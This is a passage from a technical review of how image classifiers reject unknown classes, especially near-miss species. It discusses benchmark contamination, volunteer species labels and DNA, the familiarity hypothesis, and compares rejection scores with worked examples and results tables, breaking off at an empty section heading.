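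Yang and colleagues compared how detection methods respond to changes in style and changes in class. They used ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, toys and other renditions of ImageNet classes, and ImageNet-OOD, which contains photographs of unknown classes. They sorted the images in both sets by distance from the closest ImageNet-1K image in a separate network's feature space. At similar distances, several newer methods flagged the renditions of known classes as unfamiliar more reliably than the photographs of unknown ones.

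They also zoomed in on a photograph of an ostrich, a known class. The classifier gave the same answer, but the photograph's rank among the ImageNet-OOD images fell by 38% and 40% with two of the newer methods. They then applied the methods to untrained networks, which cannot have learned any classes. The methods still responded strongly to changes in image style, so a response to an image does not by itself show that the network has detected a new class.

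ImageNet-OOD avoids much of this problem by drawing its classes from ImageNet-21K. Fi-ImageNet-1k goes further by taking unknown images from the same validation set as the known ones. Rozumnyi and colleagues acknowledge that some differences in appearance may remain. For example, an image that an annotator accepted by mistake may be less clear than a typical one.

If the known and unknown images can't all come from one source, the tester can add known-class images from the new source. Suppose a detector accepts 95% of known moths from the original cameras, 50% of known moths from a new camera and 45% of unknown moths from that camera. Comparing the unknown moths with the known moths from the original cameras (45% against 95%) would make the detector look useful. Comparing them with the known moths from the new camera (45% against 50%) shows that it rejects images mostly because of the change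 in camera.

Even test sets meant to contain far negatives can overlap with the known images. *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* (De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues, July 2026) reported finding the same photograph in both Places and ImageNet. The paper also compared ImageNet with the traditional far sets, taken from iNaturalist, Places, the scene collection SUN and a collection of textures. It used a similarity measure based on a network's features and set a threshold that 95% of ImageNet images passed. Between 93.7% and 99.3% of the supposedly unknown images also passed.

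De la Jara and colleagues say that this overlap in features is not an estimate of how common contamination is. An image of an unknown class can have features similar to those of a known class without containing a known object. The overlap does show that datasets with different names and class lists can still contain images that look alike.

### Species labels and DNA

Near-miss tests on wildlife depend on species labels that often come from volunteers. iNaturalist users suggest names for one another's sightings, and the site accepts a species name once more than two thirds of those suggesting names agree on it. Bitterwolf and colleagues generally trust these labels, which is reasonable for a test of distant classes because confusing two similar plants makes no difference if both are unknown. Such confusion matters much more when one species is known and the other is the near miss.

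Even a few mislabelled images can account for a large share of a good classifier's apparent errors. Suppose a test has 1,000 photographs labelled as near-miss species, but 30 of them show known species. A classifier that accepts 10% of true near misses and 95% of known images will accept 97 of the 970 true near misses and about 29 of the mislabelled images. Almost a quarter of its apparent errors are therefore correct. If a better classifier accepts only 2% of the true near misses, that share rises to about 60%.

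The photographs with the highest familiarity scores are the most likely to have wrong labels, so it makes sense to have an expert check them. But removing errors only from this group would favour the method that produced the scores. It is fairer for the expert to check every image, or a random sample, without seeing the scores. Agreement among volunteers doesn't confirm a label if the photograph doesn't show the feature that distinguishes the two species.

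DNA can settle some of these cases if it comes from the animal in the photograph. Chen and colleagues had DNA from the moths they photographed on Barro Colorado Island, so they did not have to rely on appearance. A sequence from another member of the species can't confirm an image's label this way.

Impiö and Raitoharju (2024), in *Improving Taxonomic Image-based Out-of-distribution Detection With DNA Barcodes*, used sequences of this second kind for a different purpose. They had 460,009 photographs of freshwater invertebrates from 39 groups, mostly species and genera. They had no DNA from the photographed animals, so they took a sequence for each group from a reference database. They trained 39 classifiers, leaving out a different group each time, and used the DNA distances to help pick out images of the missing group.

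The classifiers tended to assign images of the missing group to a known group with similar DNA, but the correlation between DNA distance and how often this happened was weak (−0.38). When the caddisfly *Polycentropus irroratus* was missing, 95% of its images were assigned to another species of the same genus. But the classifier assigned 41% of the images of *Sphaerium*, a missing genus of small clams, to the caddisfly genus *Oxyethira*, whose DNA was the second most distant from that of *Sphaerium* among the 38 known groups.

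Impiö and Raitoharju suggest testing their method on BIOSCAN-1M, a dataset that pairs insect photographs with DNA. Such pairs would also help testers check near-miss labels, as long as the reference sequences have the correct species names. A DNA match can confirm the label of a cryptic species, but testers should report these species separately, because a classifier that accepts one has not missed any visible evidence.

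## Why do classifiers accept near misses with high confidence?

Most near misses, unlike cryptic species, differ visibly from the known classes. The viceroy, for example, has a black line across its hindwing that the monarch lacks. Yet when an unknown class closely resembles a known one, classifiers tend to give it the known class's label with high confidence. Lang and colleagues call this problem the "familiarity trap".

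### The familiarity hypothesis

Dietterich and Guyer (2022) argue in *The Familiarity Hypothesis* that a score such as MLS works mainly by detecting the absence of features the network has learned, rather than the presence of new ones.

The argument starts from how a network computes a logit. For class k, the final layer multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results:

logitₖ = wₖ₁z₁ + wₖ₂z₂ + … + wₖₘzₘ

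Here zⱼ is the strength of feature j in the image and wₖⱼ is its weight for class k. Features that count as evidence for a class have positive weights for that class. An image of an unknown class usually activates few of the features for any known class, so all its logits are low. A near miss has a high logit for the class it resembles because it activates most of that class's features.

Suppose a classifier knows two moth species that differ only in wing colour, one red and one yellow. The network needs just two features, one for red wings and one for yellow. The logit for the red species is 2 × red − 2 × yellow, and the logit for the yellow species is the reverse. An unknown third species has red wings with a white spot.

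| Photograph | Red feature | Yellow feature | Logit, red species | Logit, yellow species | MLS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red species, clear view | 5 | 0 | 10 | −10 | 10 |
| Unknown red species with a white spot | 5 | 0 | 10 | −10 | 10 |
| Red species, half hidden by a leaf | 2 | 0 | 4 | −4 | 4 |
| Grey bird | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The spotted moth scores the same as the red species because the network has no feature for the spot. It also outscores the known moth behind the leaf, so no threshold could accept the known moth and reject the spotted one. If the training classes had included a spotted species, the network would have needed a feature for spots. It could then have given that feature a negative weight for the plain red species, lowering the score of any red moth with a spot.

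Garrepalli (2022), in *Oracle Analysis of Representations for Deep Open Set Detection*, gives a reason to expect this loss of detail. Naming one of k classes takes only log₂ k bits, which is one bit for two classes of moth and about ten for 1,000 classes. Training a classifier therefore does not push the network to keep the other information in the image. Dietterich and Guyer compare the effect to a 1970 experiment in which kittens raised seeing only vertical or only horizontal lines became almost blind to lines in the other direction.

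### What happens when familiar features disappear

Some of the evidence is observational. Dietterich and Guyer trained a network on six of the ten classes in CIFAR-10. Images of the known classes strongly activated about ten features on average, while images of the other four classes strongly activated about six. This pattern fits the hypothesis, but it doesn't show that the missing features caused the low scores.

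They then tested the idea by removing features. They trained a classifier on eight kinds of object, including dogs, birds and trains, and used seven others, including cats and buses, as unknown classes. They heavily blurred the known objects in the photographs but left the backgrounds alone. The AUROC for MLS fell from 67.1% to 54.0%, close to guessing, so removing familiar features was enough to make known objects score like unknown ones.

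Dietterich and Guyer also used blurring to identify which features depend on the object, and then broke down the scores of 857 unknown images. For the image with the lowest MLS, features that known objects normally activate accounted for 6.2 points of the drop in the logit, and features that known objects normally keep low accounted for another 1.1. Across all the images, the features that known objects activate explained nearly all of the variation.

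By contrast, the unknown images with the highest scores activated the familiar features even more strongly than an average image of the class the network chose. Some of these images may have been near misses, such as cats that looked like dogs, but the published breakdown combines all seven unknown classes.

This breakdown supports one half of the hypothesis better than the other, because it covers only features that change when someone blurs a known object. Blurring can't remove a marking that the known class lacks, so the breakdown omits features that respond to such markings, even though they could lower an unknown image's score. A more direct test would be to paint the viceroy's black line onto photographs of monarchs. If the hypothesis holds for near misses, the monarch logit should barely change.

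### Adding classes to teach more features

If a network misses details because it doesn't need them to tell its classes apart, training on more classes should help. Dietterich and Guyer tested this on CIFAR-100, with ten randomly chosen classes as known and ten as unknown. They trained one network on only the ten known classes and another on those ten plus the remaining 80, ignoring the 80 extra logits when computing MLS. The extra classes raised the AUROC from 75.7% to 88.6%, averaged over five random choices of classes.

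The features also became more specialised. When the network trained on ten classes, every feature was active on at least 20% of the known images. When it trained with the extra classes, many features were active on less than 20%, as one would expect of features that detect finer details.

A gain of 13 points is large, but the extra classes may not explain all of it. The network trained with them also saw about nine times as many photographs, which could improve its features even without more detailed labels. The unknown classes were also selected at random rather than chosen as near misses. For the spotted moth, extra classes would help only if some of them made the network learn about spots.

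### Species labels and broader labels

Lang and colleagues avoided the problem of extra photographs by training separate bird classifiers on the same images, labelled by species, genus, family or order. They then tested how well each classifier rejected birds outside its known groups.

The classifier trained on species was better at rejecting birds from unknown orders, families and genera than classifiers trained on the labels for each of those levels, even though those labels match the task. The classifier trained on orders had an AUROC of 73.2% on unknown orders, the one trained on families had 77.4% on unknown families, and the one trained on genera had 76.0% on unknown genera.

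The familiarity hypothesis offers a plausible explanation. A classifier trained to separate owls from ducks needs only a few broad features, and a bird from an unknown order may have some of them. A classifier trained to separate hundreds of species has to learn many more details, and a bird from an unknown order is less likely to have a combination of them that matches a known species.

This is better evidence for the effect of labels than the CIFAR-100 experiment, because the photographs stayed the same. One remaining difference is that the species have roughly equal numbers of photographs, while some orders have far more than others. This imbalance may have harmed the classifiers trained on broader groups.

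The experiment also can't be repeated at 1 hop, because a near miss there belongs to a known genus and a classifier trained on genera should accept it.

Training on species also improved accuracy on known birds. The classifier trained on orders named the correct order for 75.5% of images, averaged over the orders. When Lang and colleagues converted the species classifier's answers into orders, it was right for 85.1%. They suggest that this higher accuracy explains the better rejection, because Vaze and colleagues had found that the two are correlated.

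### Does a more accurate classifier reject better?

Vaze and colleagues found that classifiers with higher closed-set accuracy, meaning accuracy on known classes, also tended to be better at detecting unknown ones. They had worried that a very accurate classifier might fit its known classes too closely and reject unknown ones poorly. To test this, they trained a small network on several standard datasets, using an ordinary classifier and two versions of a more elaborate rejection method, with five different divisions into known and unknown classes for each dataset. The correlation between closed-set accuracy and AUROC, which measures how well a classifier separates known from unknown classes, was 0.95, where 1 means that the results fall on a straight rising line.

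Part of the correlation between classifiers' accuracy and their ability to reject unfamiliar inputs probably comes from the choice of datasets, which range from handwritten digits to varied photographs of objects. Digits are easier both to classify and to reject, so mixing them with photographs would produce a correlation even if accuracy had no effect on rejection.

The ImageNet tests avoid this problem because every network had the same known and unknown classes. Across several families of network, the correlation was 0.88 on the Hard split of the Semantic Shift Benchmark and 0.63 on the Easy split. Within a single family, five ResNets with between 18 and 152 layers, it was 0.99 on the Hard split and 1.00 on the Easy split, but each figure is based on only five points. Deeper networks may also learn better features, which could improve accuracy and rejection separately.

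Vaze and colleagues also changed how they trained a network on Tiny ImageNet, with 20 known classes and 180 unknown ones. They trained it for longer, varied the training images more, and used label smoothing, which trains the network to be slightly less than certain. Accuracy and AUROC rose together. With MSP as the score, the AUROC reached 82.7%, compared with 57.7% in an earlier team's work. This shows that better training can improve both, but not that higher accuracy causes higher AUROC.

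Vaze and colleagues base their theoretical explanation on calibration. A classifier is calibrated if, among the images it labels with 80% confidence, it is right 80% of the time. In theory, enough training data would make a classifier calibrated, so they expect more accurate classifiers to be better calibrated and to give low confidence when they should. But calibration concerns only images of the known classes, so a classifier could be perfectly calibrated on red and yellow moths and still label the spotted one as red or yellow with nearly 100% confidence.

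A simpler explanation is that more accurate classifiers give higher scores to known images, which raises AUROC even if near misses score as high as before. This has already been suggested as the reason for the gap between birds and insects.

High accuracy on known classes doesn't guarantee good rejection of unknown ones. On photographs of cars, a ResNet-50 trained by Vaze and colleagues named the correct car model 97.1% of the time, but its AUROC was only 82.2% on the harder group of unknown car models. On aircraft, accuracy was lower, at 91.7%, but AUROC on the harder unknown classes was almost the same, at 82.3%.

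Kareinen, Skyttä and colleagues (2025) nevertheless draw a practical lesson from the correlation. In *Open-Set Plankton Recognition*, they describe improving accuracy on known classes as a potentially simple way to improve rejection. This is reasonable advice for someone choosing between two otherwise similar networks. Lang and colleagues' other experiments bear on the separate question of whether rejection can improve without an improvement in accuracy.

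### Training for or against shared features

Species in the same genus share features, which may be why a near miss looks familiar. Lang and colleagues tested this by training some networks to learn more about the broader groups and others to learn less. They added separate output layers to the encoder to predict the species, genus, family and so on.

Each layer has a loss, a number that training normally tries to reduce. For one image, it is −log p, where p is the probability that the layer gives to the correct label. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11, and a probability of 0.1 gives 2.30. If L₀ is the total loss for species, L₁ for genus, L₂ for family and so on, hierarchy-supportive training minimises the sum:

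L₀ + L₁ + L₂ + …

This rewards features that help identify the broader groups as well as the species. Hierarchy-adversarial training subtracts the losses for the broader groups instead:

L₀ − λ(L₁ + L₂ + …)

The number λ sets how strongly training discourages group features. Minimising this formula directly would not work because, as Lang and colleagues point out, the genus layer could increase its own loss just by giving wrong answers, leaving the encoder's features unchanged.

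The solution is to train the genus, family and order layers to predict their groups as well as they can, while training the encoder to learn features that make those predictions harder. In ordinary training, the output layers send the encoder a gradient, which specifies how to change its features to reduce the loss. Gradient reversal flips the sign of the gradients that the genus, family and order layers send to the encoder, so the same training step improves those layers and changes the encoder's features to increase their loss. Lang and colleagues raised λ gradually from zero to a maximum, α, of 0.25.

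These are the results at 1 hop, using MLS and averaging five networks for each kind of training:

| Training | Accuracy, birds | AUROC, birds | AUPR, birds | Accuracy, insects | AUROC, insects | AUPR, insects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Species labels only | 67.4% | 68.0% | 64.8% | 82.9% | 75.3% | 74.5% |
| Hierarchy-supportive | 66.6% | 69.3% | 65.9% | 82.3% | 76.6% | 74.9% |
| Hierarchy-adversarial | 67.6% | 69.9% | 69.1% | 82.7% | 76.6% | 75.9% |

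Adversarial training slightly improved rejection of near misses for both insects and birds. Supportive training, which does the opposite, improved AUROC by the same amount for insects and by 0.6 points less for birds. That difference is about as large as the variation between individual networks.

The case for adversarial training therefore rests mainly on AUPR for birds, which rose by 4.3 points, compared with 1.1 for supportive training. Lang and colleagues count known images as positive, so AUPR gives extra weight to errors among the highest scores. Suppose a classifier ranks three known and two unknown images from most to least familiar. If the order is known, unknown, known, unknown, known, the AUROC is 50% and the AUPR is 76%. If the order is unknown, known, known, known, unknown, the AUROC is still 50%, but the AUPR falls to 64% because an unknown image ranks first. The rise for birds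 suggests that fewer near misses received the very highest scores, which are the errors that the familiarity trap describes.

Lang and colleagues also compared the three kinds of training on the eight high-scoring bird photographs mentioned earlier. The standard classifier's probability for the wrong species averaged 0.88, compared with 0.75 after adversarial training and 0.77 after supportive training. Some of that drop is probably due to how they chose the photographs. They picked ones on which one classifier did especially badly, so another classifier trained in the standard way would probably be less confident too.

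Adversarial training consistently made rejection worse at greater distances, while supportive training sometimes improved it. The familiarity hypothesis can explain this. A plant scores low partly because it lacks features that many birds share, so a network with fewer of those features is less able to reject it.

### Distances between class centres

To see how training changed the features, Lang and colleagues averaged the features of each bird species to find its centre, then measured the distances between the centres of the 1-hop unknown species and those of the known species. Adversarial training moved the unknown species away from their closest known relatives but left the larger distances roughly unchanged. Supportive training moved the unknown species closer to those relatives.

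The shift after adversarial training fits the idea that shared features cause the familiarity trap, but the shift after supportive training does not, because it brought the near misses closer to known species and AUROC still rose. Class centres are averages, so we can infer little from them about the individual photographs that score highest, and MLS depends on the weights as well as on distance. Lang and colleagues also measured the shifts with α at 0.35, rather than the 0.25 used for the main results.

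The intervention is therefore good evidence that training can change how a network handles near misses, but weaker evidence about why. Repeating the adversarial training with species sorted into random groups could test whether taxonomy matters. If the gain remained, it would have to come from a general effect of the extra output layers.

Lang and colleagues also tried different values of α. As α increased, rejection of near misses improved but closed-set accuracy fell. When α was too high, rejection got worse too. They say this contradicts Vaze and colleagues' finding. The result shows that rejection can improve without accuracy improving, but the gain was only a few points. A correlation across many networks can hold even if a particular change in training moves the two measures in opposite directions.

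### Is the distinguishing feature in the photograph?

A classifier may accept a near miss because its network never learned the distinguishing feature, because the score doesn't use it, or because the photograph doesn't show it. Better training or a better score could help in the first two cases but not in the last.

Garrepalli separated these causes on CIFAR-100, with 80 known and 20 unknown classes. He first measured the AUROC of MLS. He then trained a detector, which he calls an oracle, on the same network's features, using labelled examples of both the known and the unknown classes. No real system would have labelled examples of the unknown classes, so the oracle estimates how well a better score could do with those features. Finally, he trained a new network on all 100 classes and built an oracle on its features.

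He did this for ordinary training and for a hybrid that also trains the network to reconstruct each image, so that it keeps more detail:

| Detector | AUROC, ordinary training | AUROC, hybrid training |
|---|---|---|
| MLS | 71.7% | 72.4% |
| Oracle, same features | 78.9% | 82.5% |
| Oracle, features from all 100 classes | 80.9% | 84.5% |

With ordinary training, the features held enough information to raise the AUROC by about 7 points, but MLS did not use it. Hybrid training improved the oracle by 3.6 points and MLS by less than 1 point, a gain within the margin of error. The extra detail helped detect unknown classes but had little effect on a score that measures evidence for the known ones, as we would expect if the familiarity hypothesis is right.

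Even the best oracle fell well short of 100%. That doesn't prove the photographs lacked the necessary information, because a better network or oracle might have found more. On CIFAR-10, whose photographs are equally small, the corresponding results for ordinary training were 77.6%, 90.5% and 98.7%, so those images clearly contained nearly everything needed to tell the classes apart.

None of these classes were chosen as near misses. Some photographs of closely related species don't show the feature that distinguishes them. Many moths cover their hindwings at rest, so a photograph from above can't show the difference between two species that differ only in their hindwings. Kareinen and colleagues list subtle differences between species, varying image quality and uncertain labels among the difficulties of identifying plankton.

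The bird results give a rough idea of how much missing features could explain. If a share s of the near-miss photographs looked exactly like known species, and a perfect detector rejected the rest, the AUROC would be:

1 − s/2

For this alone to produce the standard classifier's 68.0%, s would have to be 64%. Results on known birds suggest that the true share is much smaller. The standard classifier named the correct species for 67.4% of their photographs and, according to Lang and colleagues, a species in the correct genus for 74.9%. So when it got the genus right, it also got the species right 90% of the time. That figure is somewhat inflated because some genera have only one known species, so the correct genus guarantees the correct species. Still, it indicates that most photographs show enough to separate close relatives once the network has labels for both. Most of the difficulty with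 near-miss birds therefore probably comes from what the network learned and how MLS uses it, not from the photographs.

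## Which rejection methods work on near misses?

MSP and MLS use only the classifier's outputs, which can leave out information in the network's features. Other familiarity scores use the features directly or compare the outputs of several networks. Some methods also train the network on examples of images it should reject.

### Distance from the training images

A nearest-neighbour score measures how far an image's features are from those of the most similar training image. Lang and colleagues divide each list of features by its length and then compute:

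S(x) = −minᵢ ‖ẑ(x) − ẑ(xᵢ)‖

Here ẑ is the rescaled list of features, and xᵢ is each training image in turn. The minus sign gives closer images higher scores. Rescaling removes differences in overall strength. For example, the features (3, 4) and (6, 8) both become (0.6, 0.8), so the distance between them is zero.

Mahalanobis distance compares an image with the average of each class and gives more weight to features that vary little within a class. If z is the image's list of features, μₖ is the average for class k, and the matrix Σ records how features vary around their class averages, the distance is:

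Dₖ(x) = (z − μₖ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μₖ)

The familiarity score is minus the smallest of these distances. When the features vary independently, each distance is the sum of the squared differences, each divided by that feature's variance. Suppose one feature has a standard deviation of 0.1 within a species and another has one of 2. A moth that differs from the species average by 0.5 on the first and 2 on the second has a distance of 25 + 1 = 26, nearly all of it from the first. Dividing by the variance should help with near misses that lack a marking every member of the known species has, provided the network has a feature for that marking.

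Relative Mahalanobis distance, which the RMDS score uses, is an image's distance from a known class minus its distance from the average of all the training images. Suppose a known moth in odd lighting is 40 from its own species and 35 from the overall average, while a near miss is 30 from that species and 10 from the overall average. The plain distance makes the near miss look more familiar (30 against 40). The relative distance is 20 for the near miss and 5 for the known moth, so it correctly makes the known moth look more familiar.

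Both versions have normalised forms, Mahalanobis++ and relative Mahalanobis++, which rescale every feature vector to the same length before computing the averages and variation.

### Disagreement within an ensemble

An ensemble is a group of networks trained for the same task. Lang and colleagues trained theirs from different random starting points and measured how far each member's probabilities, pₘ, were from the group's average, p_E:

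disagreement = KL(p_E ‖ p₁) + KL(p_E ‖ p₂) + …

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical:

KL(p ‖ q) = p₁ log(p₁/q₁) + … + pₙ log(pₙ/qₙ)

Suppose two networks classify images into two species. If one assigns the species probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and the other assigns 0.1 and 0.9, the average is 0.5 for each species and the disagreement score is 1.02. The score is zero if both networks assign 0.9 and 0.1, but it is also zero if both assign 0.5 and 0.5, so it doesn't measure uncertainty that all the networks share.

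### The best score changes with distance

Lang and colleagues compared these two scores with MLS on iNat2021-OSR, using ensembles of five networks. At 1 hop, MLS did best for both birds and insects:

| Score | AUROC, birds | AUPR, birds | AUROC, insects | AUPR, insects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLS | 70.1% | 65.5% | 78.0% | 76.4% |
| Ensemble disagreement | 67.0% | 59.4% | 74.6% | 65.7% |
| Nearest neighbour | 64.1% | 61.7% | 72.6% | 68.0% |

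MLS did better than ensemble disagreement up to 6 hops, but worse on the most distant images, the plants and fungi at 7 hops. One likely reason is that a near miss shares many features with one known species, so all five networks tend to give it the same wrong label. An oak tree resembles none of the known species, so each network's answer may depend more on its random starting point.

A different method performs best at 7 hops, where the negatives are plants, but this may not hold for other far negatives. The classifier may have learned plant features from the backgrounds of its training photographs, so the methods could rank differently on cars or buildings.

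Rescaling the features improved the nearest-neighbour score at 1 hop but worsened it at 7 hops. The overall strength of the features therefore seems to help with distant images but not with close relatives. This would make sense if a near miss activates the familiar features about as strongly as a known species does.

The ranking of methods also changes in Open-Insect. For the Central American classifier, Chen and colleagues report that MSP had a higher AUROC than Mahalanobis distance on local moths (86.7% versus 82.1%) but a lower one on animals that are not moths (89.0% versus 92.1%).

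### Why does MLS trail MSP on moths?

MLS's lead at 1 hop on iNat2021-OSR seems to conflict with the results on Open-Insect. In the first version of Open-Insect, Chen and colleagues reported an AUROC of 75.0% for MLS and 86.9% for MSP on local moths in north-eastern North America. The final version has a similar gap of 13 points. Its three training runs had a standard deviation of 3.1 points for MLS and 0.3 for MSP, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

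The conflict is less direct than it looks, because Lang and colleagues' comparison of the three scores did not include MSP. MSP might have beaten MLS there too. The gap on moths still needs explaining, since it is large in two regions and almost absent in the third:

| Classifier | AUROC on local moths, MSP | AUROC on local moths, MLS |
|---|---|---|
| North-eastern North America | 86.7% | 73.8% |
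| Western Europe | 86.0% | 70.7% |
| Central America | 86.7% | 86.5% |
| Central America, pretrained on ImageNet-1K | 86.0% | 87.6% |
| North-eastern North America, with LogitNorm | 77.5% | 80.6% |
| Western Europe, with LogitNorm | 76.9% | 80.8% |

Class imbalance is one possible cause. The species in iNat2021-OSR have similar numbers of photographs, while Open-Insect has many for some species and few for others. A classifier may learn to give higher logits to common species, so an unknown moth that resembles a common species could get a higher score than a moth from a rare known species.

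Chen and colleagues tested a correction for class size on the energy score, log(exp(z₁) + … + exp(zₙ)), but not on MLS. The energy score is close to the largest logit when that logit is well above the rest. In north-eastern North America, the correction lowered the energy score's AUROC from 72.8% to 70.8%. This is evidence against a simple effect of class size, but training on equal numbers of photographs per class would be a better test.

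The training recipes differ too. Lang and colleagues trained for 100 passes through the data with a standard algorithm, stochastic gradient descent. Chen and colleagues trained for 120 passes with a different algorithm, AdamW, and shrank the photographs to 126 by 126 pixels. They used this recipe in all three regions, and MLS matched MSP in Central America, so the recipe can't be the whole explanation.

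The recipe could still matter in combination with the amount of data. Counting repeats, the north-eastern American classifier processed about 104 million images during training and the Central American one about 9 million, compared with about 21 million for birds and 40 million for insects in iNat2021-OSR. Once a classifier names most training images correctly, it can keep reducing its loss by making the logits larger, so very long training might distort their scale.

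Differences in the overall size of the logits would affect MLS more than MSP. Adding the same number to every logit raises MLS by that number but leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged. Suppose a known moth has logits of 8, 5 and 4, and an unknown one has 10, 9 and 9. MLS ranks the unknown moth as more familiar. MSP gives 0.94 for the known moth and 0.58 for the unknown one, so it ranks them correctly. An unknown moth that partly resembles several known species could produce logits like these.

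Results with LogitNorm also support this explanation. This training method divides the logits by their length as a vector when computing the loss, so scaling them up does not reduce the loss. With LogitNorm, MLS beat MSP by 3 to 4 points in both regions where it had trailed. However, both scores were still lower than the ordinary classifier's MSP, and Chen and colleagues trained each LogitNorm network only once.

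A smaller Central American test used 71 of the 636 known species and most of the same unknown moths. MSP fell by about 3 points, to 83.9%, while MLS fell by 12 points, to 74.6%. MLS therefore depends heavily on which known species are in the test, consistent with some species receiving higher logits than others.

Logit scale is the best-supported explanation of the three, although the reason for the distortion in the two larger regions is still unclear. Measuring MSP on iNat2021-OSR would help settle this, as would retraining the north-eastern American classifier on a smaller sample with equal numbers of photographs per species. Anyone choosing between MSP and MLS can compute both from the same logits, so it makes sense to test both on local data.

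### Rankings on ImageNet

Mahalanobis scores did best on Fi-ImageNet-1k, the test built from ImageNet's labelling mistakes. Rozumnyi and colleagues compared 21 methods on each of eight classifiers, and one of the normalised Mahalanobis scores had the lowest FPR95 on six of them. The table shows the FPR95 of seven methods on four of the classifiers:

| Score | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 | EVA02-L | DINOv3-7B |
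|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 85.8% | 78.3% | 70.5% | 80.2% |
| MLS | 87.0% | 74.4% | 67.8% | 71.6% |
| Nearest neighbours | 91.5% | 83.5% | 75.3% | 84.0% |
| Mahalanobis | 91.0% | 69.2% | 66.7% | 93.0% |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 83.7% | 70.2% | 66.4% | 70.2% |
| Mahalanobis++ | 82.3% | 69.0% | 65.0% | 74.8% |
| Relative Mahalanobis++ | 80.2% | 70.5% | 65.0% | 64.4% |

On those six classifiers, the best Mahalanobis score beat the best method of any other kind by only 1.4 to 2.9 points, or 9 to 19 of the 655 images. The choice of Mahalanobis variant mattered much more on some networks. With DINOv3-7B, plain Mahalanobis distance accepted 93.0% of the unknown images, and using both the relative distance and normalised features reduced this to 64.4%. On ViT-B/16, the four variants differed by at most 1.5 points.

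Whether MSP or MLS works better depends on the measure. MLS had the better FPR95 on seven of the eight classifiers but the better AUROC on only three. MSP had the better AUROC on four, and the two tied on one. A score can therefore rank the images better overall and still accept more near misses at the threshold a deployer chooses.

Pretraining may help the distance scores. When Chen and colleagues started their Central American classifier from a network pretrained on ImageNet-1K, which contains no moths, relative Mahalanobis distance became the best of the scores that needed no extra training. Its AUROC on local moths rose from 85.0% to 89.0%, while MSP's fell from 86.7% to 86.0%.

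### An industrial test

In *ICONIC-444*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) tested 22 rejection methods on photographs of small objects falling through a sorting machine. The dataset has over 3.1 million images of 444 classes, mostly foods. They trained classifiers for four tasks: naming 7 kinds of almond product, 12 varieties of wheat, 29 seeds and kernels, and 324 foods. The near unknown classes were the other food classes, and the far ones were materials such as glass and stone.

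Here are some of the results for the near classes, averaged over the four tasks, two kinds of network and three training runs. FPR99 is like FPR95, but with a threshold that accepts 99% of known images:

| Score | FPR95 | FPR99 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 35.7% | 54.6% | 88.1% |
| Nearest neighbours | 43.8% | 65.5% | 84.3% |
| OpenMax | 44.1% | 80.2% | 86.5% |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 45.3% | 64.3% | 83.0% |
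| Mahalanobis | 48.2% | 68.3% | 82.3% |
| MLS | 59.1% | 79.1% | 78.3% |
| MSP | 68.8% | 87.8% | 79.9% |

GRAM did best. It checks whether features in several layers occur together as they did on the training images. Scores that use features generally beat MSP and MLS. Krumpl and colleagues attribute this to the controlled photographs, which have the same blue background and lighting. They found that training on such images gives each class a more regular pattern of features, making departures easier to detect.

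GRAM's success did not carry over to moths. With Open-Insect's Central American classifier, it had an AUROC of 46.1% on local moths, slightly worse than guessing. Chen and colleagues could not run it for the other two regions because it needed too much memory.

The ICONIC-444 results also average over many classes that are not near misses. For the almond classifier, "near" covers 380 other food classes, including pasta and sweets. With one of the two networks, GRAM accepted 79.4% of blanched peanuts, an understandable mistake, but it also accepted 90.6% of wood pellets. The test shows that the ranking from iNat2021-OSR doesn't hold in every field, but it is weaker evidence of how the methods rank on the closest classes alone.

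### Training on examples to reject

The familiarity scores discussed so far need no images from outside the known classes. If such images are available, they can be used during training as auxiliary outliers, which are examples the network learns to reject.

Outlier exposure trains the classifier to give every known class the same probability when the image is an outlier. With K known classes, the loss for a known image of class y and an outlier is:

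−log p_y(known image) − (λ/K) × [log p₁(outlier) + … + log p_K(outlier)]

The number λ sets the weight of the outliers in the loss. Suppose there are four known classes and λ is 1. If the network gives each class a probability of 0.25 for an outlier, the sum in brackets adds 1.39 to the loss. If it gives one class 0.97 and the others 0.01 each, the sum adds 3.46. Training therefore discourages confident answers on outliers.

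MixOE blends a known image with an outlier and blends their targets in the same proportion. If 70% of the blend comes from a known moth and there are four classes, the target is 0.7 + 0.3/4 = 0.775 for the correct species and 0.075 for each of the others. This trains the network to lose confidence gradually as an image moves away from a known class.

Energy training pushes the energy score above one limit for known images and below a lower limit for outliers.

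Chen and colleagues proposed two simpler methods that add a second output layer to the network. NovelBranch gives this layer one output for each known species and a single output for all outliers. Extended gives it a separate output for each auxiliary species. Both layers share an encoder, so learning to recognise outliers can change the features both receive. After training, only the original layer names the species and produces the familiarity score.

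The familiarity score has to suit how the classifier was trained. After outlier exposure, the AUROC on local moths in north-eastern North America was 79.8% with maximum softmax probability (MSP) but 56.4% with maximum logit score (MLS). Outlier exposure trains the classifier to give outliers equal class probabilities but doesn't limit the size of the logits, so an outlier with logits of 10, 10 and 10 meets the target and still gets a high MLS. Energy training does limit their size, and after it MLS did better than MSP, with 87.4% against 81.9%.

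### Keeping the test out of the training data

Auxiliary outliers can make a test too easy if they include the unknown test species or help the classifier learn to recognise them. For each region of Open-Insect, Chen and colleagues removed every auxiliary species that was also a known species or in an unknown moth test set. They also removed every genus that appeared among the unknown test species but not among the known ones.

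For example, *Xystopeplus rufago* is an unknown test species in north-eastern North America, and none of the classifier's known species shares its genus. If training used other *Xystopeplus* moths as outliers, the network could learn to reject anything that looked like *Xystopeplus*. Rejecting *X. rufago* would then not show that the network could reject a genus absent from its training data.

The genus *Abagrotis* stays in the auxiliary set because it also contains known species. *A. alternata* is known, *A. magnicupida* is an unknown test species, and *A. trigona* can be an auxiliary outlier. The network can't reject the whole genus without rejecting *A. alternata*, so it has to learn differences between species. Some of these differences may help it reject *A. magnicupida*, but a monitoring project could get the same help by collecting photographs of related species.

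The rule applies only at the genus level. In the Central American test, 1,273 of the 4,662 Australian species belong to families with no known species. The auxiliary set could still contain other genera from those families, so a network could learn to reject a whole family. This may have inflated some of the gains on Australian moths. The local results are less likely to be inflated, because only 44 of the 1,724 local species belong to such families.

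### When do auxiliary species help?

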